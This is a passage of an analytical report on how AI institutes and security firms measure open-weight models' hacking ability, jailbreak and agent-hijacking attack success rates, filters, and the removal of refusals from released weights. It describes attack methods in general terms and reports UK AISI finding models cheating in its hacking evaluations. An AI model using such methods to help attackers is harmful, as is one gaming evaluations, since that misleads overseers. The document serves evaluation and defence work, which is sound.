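| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 56.2 | 83.8 | 93.1 | Opus 4, 66.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 73.6 | 90.4 | 95.7 | GPT-5.5, 81.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 75.3 | 91.4 | 97.8 | Mythos Preview, 89.6 |

By 2026 the mathematics test was so easy that it no longer separated the models. The software scores kept rising, but the measured gap with the best American model depends on which American models CAISI included. In its Kimi K2 Thinking results, CAISI compared the model with GPT-5 and Opus 4, although Anthropic had released the stronger Opus 4.5 the month before. Including Opus 4.5 would probably have made Kimi look further behind.

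### Kimi K3 and small samples

Kimi K3 does not quite fit this series, because UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July 2026, four days before anyone could download the weights, according to the news site Forkast. The institutes ran only a selection of hacking tests, which NIST attributes to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They estimated the model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models.

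Kimi K3 earned 32% of the flags on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 earned 24%. In an earlier report on GLM-5.2, CAISI gave the model's score on the same benchmark as 21.4%. NIST does not explain the change, which is about a third as large as Kimi K3's lead.

A model can collect many flags without completing an attack. The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20.

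With zero successes in 41 tries, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 0 to 8.6%. At a rate of 8.6%, the chance of 41 failures in a row would be (1 − 0.086)^41, or about 2.5%. Kimi K3 would then succeed about once in 12 tries, which could be enough for a patient attacker. The interval also treats the 41 tasks as a random sample of similar ones. All of them concern one unusually well-defended piece of software, and Kimi K3 might do better against a weaker target. Still, the sample is easily large enough to show that Kimi K3 was well behind models that succeeded on about half the tasks.

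The institutes also ran Kimi K3 ten times on "The Last Ones", a cyber range built by UK AISI that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. With a limit of 100 million tokens per run, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of the ten runs.

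One success in ten runs shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but gives only a very rough idea of how often. The 95% interval for the success rate is 0.3% to 44.5%. Ten more runs would have about a 2.5% chance of producing another success if the true rate were at the bottom of that range, and would almost certainly produce one if it were at the top.

Ten runs are better at showing large differences between models. Kimi K3 completed the range in 1 of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in 6 and 7 of theirs. If Kimi K3 were as reliable as the better of those two, a split at least as uneven as 1 against 7 would occur about 2% of the time. The corresponding figure for 1 against 6 is about 6%, so that difference is suggestive but could be due to chance.

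NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network used in the test has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route through it, so success there does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended company.

Hacking results are also a poor guide to Kimi K3's general ability. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* placed the model third overall, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. Moonshot may have chosen benchmarks that suited its model, or Kimi K3 may be weaker at hacking than at other work. A full set of independent tests on the released weights would help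 settle this. UK AISI said in July that it intended to test Kimi K3 further once the weights were out, but as of 25 November its blog listed no such test.

### UK AISI's study of the lag

UK AISI used its own tasks to measure how far open-weight models lag behind leading closed models in hacking ability. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and looked for the earliest leading closed models with similar results. It concluded that the open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

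The larger part of the study was 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as cryptography or taking apart a compiled program. UK AISI grades the tasks by how much experience a person would need to do them: 18 need only a general technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed models at all four levels, but the top level has only eight tasks, so each one is worth 12.5 percentage points.

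The other part was a cyber range called The Last Ones, which each model attempted ten times. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. UK AISI considers the range weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has few ranges and many tasks.

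On the cyber range, V4 Pro lagged the leading closed models by more than seven months. It finished below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading closed models for hacking even when it came out. The headline estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag fits GLM-5.2 well, but it fits V4 Pro only on the narrow tasks.

A lag in months can also shrink while the difference in ability grows. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of February 2026, but in April Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever measured. On CAISI's run of ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high as GLM-5.2. UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether future open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Defenders who rely on the four-month figure will have more time than they expect if open-weight models take a year to do so, and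 less if they take three months.

Other estimates of the lag vary with the subject and the tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for hacking. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind American ones, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, pays experts to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR found that DeepSeek models from mid-2025 were about as capable as leading models from late 2024. In August 2026, the newest Chinese model in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* was still Kimi K2 Thinking, added the previous November. It succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts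 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis co-written by Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs the AI benchmark WeirdML.

Human time is easy to understand but an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) applied item response theory to METR's results and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much smaller step for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. CAISI avoids this problem by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' own results, although its points have no meaning outside its own set of tests.

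### Why the scores may be too low

UK AISI expects its scores for open-weight models to be slightly low. Closed models might also have scored higher with more effort, so weak elicitation makes the estimated lag too long only if it lowered the open-weight models' scores more. That is plausible, because institutes have worked with American developers for years and have more experience with their models.

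Token limits are another cause. Two studies summarised on UK AISI's blog, one done with the security firm Irregular, found that models solve more hacking tasks when testers let them use more tokens. Raising the limit also changed how fast the best models appeared to be improving. The limit may affect comparisons between models less than it affects their scores. When UK AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used its full set of 96 narrow tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

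The same number of tokens, however, costs far more with some models than with others. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times and would need only one run to succeed. UK AISI used other hosting providers for the open-weight models, so its costs may have differed, but the price gap is large enough that a test with equal dollar budgets could rank the models differently.

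Some errors make scores too high. A model that finds a shortcut to the answer can get credit for a skill it lacks, and UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Evaluators therefore need to read the record of what the model did before they trust a high score. A low score may also understate what the model can do.

### Objections to CAISI's comparisons

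In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI attributes the difference to its use of some tests that DeepSeek did not report and two whose questions are not public. Critics could object that an American agency chose tests on which a Chinese model would do badly, and that outsiders cannot check them.

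CAISI addressed the first half of this criticism in advance by committing to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. The second half applies to only a small part of the evidence. Of the nine benchmarks in the V4 Pro evaluation, only PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 had non-public questions, and the independent ARC Prize Foundation wrote ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public.

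Evaluators have good reason to keep some questions private, since a developer may train on public ones, deliberately or by accident. In *How far behind are open models*, Ihle's team recorded when the first closed model and the first open-weight model passed successive score levels, usually five percentage points apart, on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models trailed closed models by 8 to 10 months on the eight private benchmarks and by 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones. The most natural explanation is that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do.

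Ihle's team also gives reasons why private tests could exaggerate the lag. To keep questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose installations are sometimes faulty. CAISI avoided this by hosting the weights itself and checking its scores against the developer's. Its hosting doesn't correct for the fact that some closed developers had access to questions from supposedly private tests, including ARC-AGI-2, which may have raised their models' scores.

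CAISI's presentation of the V4 Pro results is easier to criticise than its choice of tests. One chart shows the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported beside benchmarks from CAISI's own set "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". The chart therefore shows CAISI's least favourable results for V4 Pro and omits the mathematics tests on which the model nearly matched GPT-5.5, but the eight-month estimate uses the whole set. CAISI also promised an in-depth description of PortBench in May 2026, but its July report described the test in two sentences.

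In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. Its evidence was that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. This is reasonable evidence that a buyer could find a cheaper American model of about the same quality, but it does not show that American models in general were cheaper.

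To compare V4 Pro's cost with that of American models, CAISI excluded those that performed much worse or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the figures exclude money spent on failed attempts. It also used the developers' advertised prices, which don't apply to someone running the weights on their own machines.

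Excluding expensive models also removed the comparison that most favours V4 Pro. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a closed model, on UK AISI's narrow tasks, so the two were comparable in that field at least. CAISI's comparison is more useful to a company choosing between cheap models, but it doesn't show how little an attacker would have to pay for the hacking ability of a leading model from five months earlier.

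Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind." CAISI's scores support that claim for hacking, where DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 40.0% on Cybench and GPT-5 scored 73.5%, but not for general knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, V3.1 scored 89.0% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. V3.1 also beat Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics tests. It beat OpenAI's gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of the eight benchmarks in CAISI's December 2025 table. A company that wanted to download a model could reasonably have chosen DeepSeek based on those scores.

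Lutnick also called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", a political judgement that capability scores cannot support or refute. The same politics probably did not distort CAISI's measurements, since its later reports included results that favoured foreign models. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than its American rival on most tests, reversing the cost finding NIST had announced seven months earlier, and reported that Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 in mathematics.

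## Tests of refusals, jailbreaks and agent hijacking

A model that can hack is less dangerous if it refuses to help criminals. Outside testers usually sum up how well a model resists jailbreaks and hijacking as an attack success rate, a percentage that depends heavily on how they set up the test.

### How testers calculate an attack success rate

The tester starts with a set of requests. CAISI's hacking set has 30, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. The technology company Cisco drew 50 at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests. The tester then picks one or more attacks, sends the requests and grades the answers, often using another AI model. The grader has to decide whether a vague or half-useful answer counts as a success.

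Suppose a tester has ten requests, two jailbreaks and two models. Model A answers six requests under the first jailbreak and two under the second, including one it also answered under the first. Model B answers two under the first and five others under the second. Three of A's six answers under the first jailbreak are too vague to use, while all of B's are useful.

| How the tester calculates the rate | Model A | Model B |
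|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak on both models | 60% | 20% |
| Second jailbreak on both models | 20% | 50% |
| Most effective jailbreak for each model | 60% | 50% |
| A request counts if either jailbreak works | 70% | 70% |
| Most effective jailbreak for each model, useful answers only | 30% | 50% |
| Most effective jailbreak for each model, with ten more requests that both always answer | 80% | 75% |

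Depending on the row, Model A looks three times as easy to jailbreak as Model B, equally easy, or less than half as easy, and every row is a valid calculation. Choosing the most effective jailbreak for each model comes closest to what a real attacker would do, since attackers keep trying until something works. Using the same jailbreak on every model is simpler, but the result may mostly show which developer had already trained its model against that jailbreak.

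Choosing the best attack also lets luck raise the score. If a tester tries 30 jailbreaks on ten requests each, and each jailbreak works 10% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one will work on three or more requests. The tester would then report a success rate of 30% or higher, even though the true rate is 10%. CAISI avoids this problem in its hijacking tests by choosing the best attack on one set of scenarios and measuring its success on another, but it describes no such step for its jailbreak tests.

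Results also depend on the number of attempts. Cisco counted a request as broken if its program found any jailbreak that worked on it. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public jailbreaking contests, reports the success rate per attempt. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* describes a November 2026 contest in which participants sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which worked. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

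If each attempt has the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For ten attempts, this gives 3% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 70% for the Nvidia model. For 100 attempts, it gives 26% and nearly 100%. Real attempts are not independent, because some attackers are much better than others. Only 1,179 of the contest's 4,508 participants broke any model. Still, a low success rate per attempt offers little protection when attackers can easily make many attempts and nobody bans their accounts.

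### CAISI's results for DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and found R1-0528 the most secure. NIST reports that, with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. TechRepublic reports 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American ones, but the gap exceeds 80 percentage points in both accounts.

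CAISI also found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. NIST's announcement gives this ratio but not the two underlying rates. A rate cannot exceed 100%, so the American models' average was at most 8.3%. R1-0528 followed almost all of the malicious instructions if the American average was close to that limit, and 12% of them if it was 1%. A cautious company might be able to manage a 12% rate with other protections.

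In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and someone else is harmed, while in a hijacking the user is the victim. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped CAISI's report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The hijacking result is a good argument for such a ban, at least for agents that can open files and send email. The jailbreak result has little bearing on it, since few civil servants are likely to use a model on a work device to help commit a crime.

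### CAISI's results for GLM-5.2

By July 2026, the results for Chinese models were more mixed. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on HijackEval, its private test of agent hijacking in a simulated office. It used 31 attacks from public sources for four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions in an email, a calendar entry or a document. For each of the 12 combinations of task and hiding place, CAISI chose the attack that worked best on the model it was testing. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

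Public attacks are a weak test because a developer can train its model to ignore them. CAISI therefore also used an automated system that writes attacks, tries them and searches for stronger ones tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The search covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs per model. It shows that GLM-5.2 can be hijacked but gives little evidence of how often that would happen in other kinds of work.

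CAISI ran earlier experiments in a wider range of settings, using AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. An agent that resists hidden instructions in an email may still follow them on a travel website, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 do not cover whether it does this.

Jailbreaks mostly failed to overcome GLM-5.2's refusals of openly malicious hacking requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make the model's answers less detailed. A likely reason for the lost detail is that jailbreaks often put a request inside a story or a strange format, and the model focuses its answer on the story or format.

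GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer could score as high as a correct one. Because CAISI reports no matching test with harmless biology questions, readers cannot tell whether the American models were better at recognising dangerous questions or refused more biology questions of every kind.

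The most worrying result was that GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten of the ExploitBench tasks, which ask the model, working as an agent, to produce a working attack on Chrome.

### Why a model refuses the question and does the task

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for help with hacking, but it built attacks when CAISI gave it tasks that called for them. The main difference was that the 30 requests stated a malicious purpose. CAISI included the purpose because many hacking techniques have legitimate uses, and a request without a stated purpose may come from a defender.

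An ExploitBench task is not evidence of bad intentions, because security researchers build such attacks as part of their job. The work also consists of small steps, such as compiling the program, reading a crash report and adjusting a memory address, most of which look like ordinary debugging. If a model learned to refuse from examples of openly harmful questions, these steps may look nothing like those examples.

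CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with hacking when the request isn't openly malicious. That makes a high refusal rate much less reassuring, since a criminal can leave out their purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards had the same weakness in joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI.

Whether a model should refuse such tasks is a harder question. A model that refuses them is less useful to people who find and fix flaws, and they can switch to one that refuses less. A hosted service can also, for example, verify customers' identities or watch for patterns of attack across many conversations. A developer that publishes weights has to build its whole policy into the model, which usually can't distinguish a defender from an attacker.

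### The security firms' tests in 2025

Security companies produced much of the early public evidence on these models. Shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreaking program on it and found a jailbreak for all 50 HarmBench requests they tested. The test cost less than $50.

A sample of 50 is large enough to show that R1 had very weak protection, but too small to show that it was the worst model in the test. All 50 attacks on R1 succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 92.9% to 100% for the true success rate. OpenAI's o1 had a rate of 26%, and the other models ranged from 36% to 96%, according to SecurityWeek. The model at 96% refused only two of the 50 requests. If two equally weak models refuse two requests between them, there is about a 50% chance that both refusals come from the same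 model. Commenters on Cisco's post pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 86%, had also not done much better than R1.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety, but the test cannot show this. That would require comparing similar models trained with and without those methods. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put little effort into making R1 resist jailbreaks. GPT-4o, an expensive model, also did badly on the same test.

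In May 2025, the security firm Enkrypt AI tested Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12B, two Mistral models that can read images as well as text. The AI Track's *Mistral AI Models Under Fire for Generating Harmful Content* reports that about 68% of the firm's harmful prompts drew harmful content, and that human evaluators assessed the answers. Enkrypt AI reported that the models were 60 times as likely as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text related to child sexual exploitation, and 18 to 40 times as likely to give dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

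Large ratios like these are unstable because they depend on very small numbers for the safer models. If Pixtral-Large answered 60 of 100 prompts and GPT-4o answered one, the ratio would be 60, but one more answer from GPT-4o would cut it to 30. The 68% success rate is easier to interpret and is alarming even without a comparison.

Enkrypt AI also presented the comparison carelessly. A caption in its *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) gives only the upper figure of 40 for weapons information, and names Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model than the one in the press release. These slips make the basic finding hard to check, but they don't make it wrong.

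Unlike CAISI, Enkrypt AI tested hosted versions of the models. It accessed Pixtral-Large through Amazon's cloud service and Pixtral-12B through Mistral, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI models 60 times more prone to generate child sexual exploitation* (2025). Mistral's models therefore did badly even with whatever filters the hosting companies had added.

### Later tests by FAR.AI

By 2026, the newest open-weight models refused nearly all harmful requests that were made plainly. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in California, found that this made little difference once an attacker put in some effort. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. It refused every plain request, but three different attacks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every subject.

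The most effective attack took about 15 minutes of work. Someone had already posted it on social media for use against an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4 Pro without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, whereas jailbreaks tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

FAR.AI found the same pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of plain requests and, when under attack, with up to 99.4%. Moonshot's filtering of the training material can limit what a jailbroken model can do, but it does not make the model harder to jailbreak.

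These results also show that a test made up only of plain requests is nearly useless for comparing current models, because V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro would both get almost perfect scores on it.

FAR.AI measures closed models differently, by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines a "universal jailbreak" as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into their basic parts, used a program to recombine the parts into several hundred thousand prompts, and calculated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each model.

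FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak, an attack that worked in every subject, for xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58, and one for hacking alone for $24. It jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

When nearly every model can be broken eventually, the cost of breaking it is a more useful measure than the success rate of attacks, because it shows how much effort an attacker needs. The measured cost still depends on the tester's tools. An expert could break some of these models far more easily, and FAR.AI deliberately left some known attacks out of the test. The results also show that a hosted American model can be poorly protected.

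### Chinese testers

In China, Concordia AI has run a monitoring platform since 2025 that covers 15 leading developers from several countries. Its first report, which it summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, included a test with 31 jailbreak methods. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100, and 20% scored below 60. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT were the only model families that stayed above 80 in every test.

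The models were particularly weak in biology. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of the models refused more than 80% of the time, and 35% refused less than 20% of the time. Concordia AI found that open-weight models were about as safe as closed models overall but did notably worse in biology. CAISI found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2 the following year.

Concordia AI has since reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the headline of its report for early 2026, listed in its *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a Chinese think tank with links to the state tested coding models and found that most had insufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

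These findings are useful partly because the testers have no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad. Concordia AI ranked two American companies' models highest, as most American testers do.

DeepSeek later hired Concordia AI to test an August 2026 version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the two sides agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. Those are good terms, although a tester that hopes for more such work still has some reason to be lenient. The assessment does report unfavorable results. The new version was much safer than its predecessor, but jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

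### Whether the testers rank models alike

Stanford University's HELM project runs the same tests on many models, so its scores are easier to compare than those from separate teams. The Future of Life Institute collected some of these scores in *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). The first includes HarmBench, the collection Cisco used. The second, AIR-Bench, covers a wider range of content, security, social and legal risks. A score of 1 is the safest on both.

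| Model | Weights | HarmBench | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | closed | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 235B | open | not tested | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | open | not tested | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek R1 | open | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Grok-4 | closed | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The six models included in both tests rank in almost the same order on each. Only Gemini and Llama swap places, and they are 0.01 apart on HarmBench. The order does not follow the developer's country or whether the weights are open. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored above Google's Gemini, and xAI's closed Grok-4 scored below DeepSeek's open-weight R1.

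R1 scored 0.47 on HarmBench in HELM's test, although Cisco's program had jailbroken it on every HarmBench request it tried. The results probably differ because Cisco kept searching for a jailbreak that worked on each request, while HELM gave every model standard prompts. Tests that use the same benchmark can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

Averages can also hide a serious weakness. R1 averaged 0.87 over HELM's five safety tests despite a low score on HarmBench, because it scored at least 0.95 on the other four. Most models scored close to 1 on those four, so nearly all the difference between models' averages came from HarmBench.

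Different testers largely agree on which developers' models rank highest and lowest. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI did best in HELM, in Concordia AI's first report and in FAR.AI's comparison of four closed models. xAI's models came last in HELM and in FAR.AI's comparison. CAISI, Cisco and FAR.AI all found DeepSeek's models easy to jailbreak.

The order in the middle is less certain, as is the overall comparison between open-weight and closed models. In 2025, Concordia AI found the two groups broadly equal. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models did worst in a newer comparison of AI agents. The best closed models may have pulled ahead during the year, but the two comparisons also covered different models and behaviour.

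University researchers have tried to broaden such comparisons. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* describes a January 2026 comparison of American and Chinese models using the same procedures, including known jailbreaks and tests in 18 languages. A model that learned to refuse mainly from English examples may answer a request in another language that it would refuse in English, so a ranking based on English prompts alone could be wrong for much of the world.

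### Comparing bare weights with hosted services

CAISI's refusal and hijacking tests compared GLM-5.2 without filters to American services with their filters on, so some of the gap could come from the filters rather than the models.

Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro with and without filters. Under jailbreak attacks, the filters raised the model's safety scores by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest improvement in biology. With filters on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the study. A tester who compared a filtered V4 Pro with an unfiltered rival could therefore mistake the effect of DeepSeek's filters for safer training.

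In 2025, CAISI found a gap of 86 points, from 8% to 94%. If filters made as much difference in CAISI's test as in Concordia AI's, they would explain between about a fifth and just over half of that gap. This estimate is rough, because the two teams used different requests, attacks and versions of the model. But it suggests that the American advantage came partly from the filters and partly from the models themselves.

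Two other results support this. FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro through DeepSeek's official service for software developers, not through downloaded weights, and succeeded 98 to 100% of the time, so any filters DeepSeek was using there in May 2026 did not stop the attacks. One of the four American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation was gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. If CAISI included it in the jailbreak test, where none of the American models complied more than 12% of the time, then a model without a filter can also resist most jailbreaks.

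CAISI could have measured the effect directly in 2026 by running its harmful requests on the unfiltered versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 from its capability tests. This would have compared only the refusals trained into each model, but CAISI reported no such test. It could also have included an American open-weight model, or put the same filter around every model. The published comparison doesn't show whether Z.ai trains its models to refuse less reliably than American developers do, but any of these tests would have.

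The unequal comparison is still the right one for a company deciding between a hosted American model and its own copy of GLM-5.2. A company that picks GLM-5.2 can add filters, but has to choose, pay for and maintain them itself. Neither kind of comparison covers a skilled attacker who has the weights and can remove the refusals altogether.

### Commercial interests

In its post on R1, Cisco recommended that companies use third-party guardrails, meaning filters from someone other than the model's developer. It said the method resembled the one in its product AI Defense. Enkrypt AI also sells security for AI systems.

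PromptArmor, another security firm, advertises that its hijacking test, *FrontierBreach*, has the highest attack success rates on leading models from every provider and is the only known test to have hijacked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Such a test is good at finding weaknesses that others have missed, but it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will meet a successful attack, because its designers looked for the attacks that work best.

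Gray Swan has a similar interest, since contests draw attention to its security business. The company offered $300,000 in prizes when it relaunched its contests in October 2026, according to Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Prizes give skilled people a reason to try hard. Gray Swan also hides the models' names from participants, so they can't easily favour one developer.

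An evaluator can also have a commercial interest in a reassuring result. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reported that a Chinese open-weight model matched or beat Claude and GPT in safety tests by Holistic AI. The company sells a platform that helps businesses use such models safely, so it gains if customers decide that the models are good enough to adopt but still need outside protection.

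The best check on a firm's result is a similar finding from a tester with different interests. Two such findings give some support to Cisco's result for R1. CAISI, which doesn't sell filters, found that R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests under a jailbreak, and Concordia AI, working for DeepSeek, found that a much later model was still vulnerable. No comparable finding confirms Enkrypt AI's ratio of 60, but the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral an F for current harms, which is at least consistent with the claim that Mistral's models were poorly protected.

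## Tests of what a model can do once its refusals are removed

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can remove its refusals at will by changing the model itself, whereas a jailbreak uses carefully worded prompts to get past the refusals of an unchanged model.

### The lower-bound argument

An attacker with a copy of the weights can use the model as released, remove its refusals, or train it further in a dangerous subject. Each option produces a version of the model, m, with its own score, S(m), on a test of dangerous ability. What matters for misuse is the best version the attacker can afford to make:

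worst case = the maximum of S(m) over all affordable versions.

The released model is one of those versions, so its score cannot exceed the worst case and may be far below it.

Refusals can make a model's test score understate what it knows. If a model refuses a share r of the questions and answers the rest with accuracy a, its score is (1 − r) × a, so a model that refuses every question scores zero, however much it knows. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a mild example. Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, refused 4.9% of the questions in a test of advanced biology and scored 37.9% overall, compared with 39.8% on the questions it did not refuse.

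CAISI calls its refusal results a lower bound, but it did not test any model with the trained-in refusals removed, even in its capability tests, where it switched off the American services' filters.

Refusals probably hid very little of GLM-5.2's or DeepSeek V4 Pro's hacking ability. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks, and UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the task a few times. Further training might still have increased either model's hacking ability.

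In 2023, researchers cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1% for under $200, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, written by Tech Against Terrorism director Adam Hadley for CTC at West Point. Larger models are harder to alter, but Hadley also cites experiments from July 2026 in which Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin removed refusals from Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2. People share altered models on the same sites as the originals, so users may not need any technical skill to get one.

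Hadley's organisation included two altered models in a July 2026 pilot test of 27 models. It sent the models requests for help with terrorism, one at a time and without jailbreaks, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, 57% of answers were full refusals.

A compliance rate of 100% shows that the refusals are gone, but it doesn't measure the quality of the answers. Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, so the altered copy may answer more requests but answer them less well than the original could. To find the worst case, a tester has to remove the refusals with as little damage as possible and then measure what the model can do.

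### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

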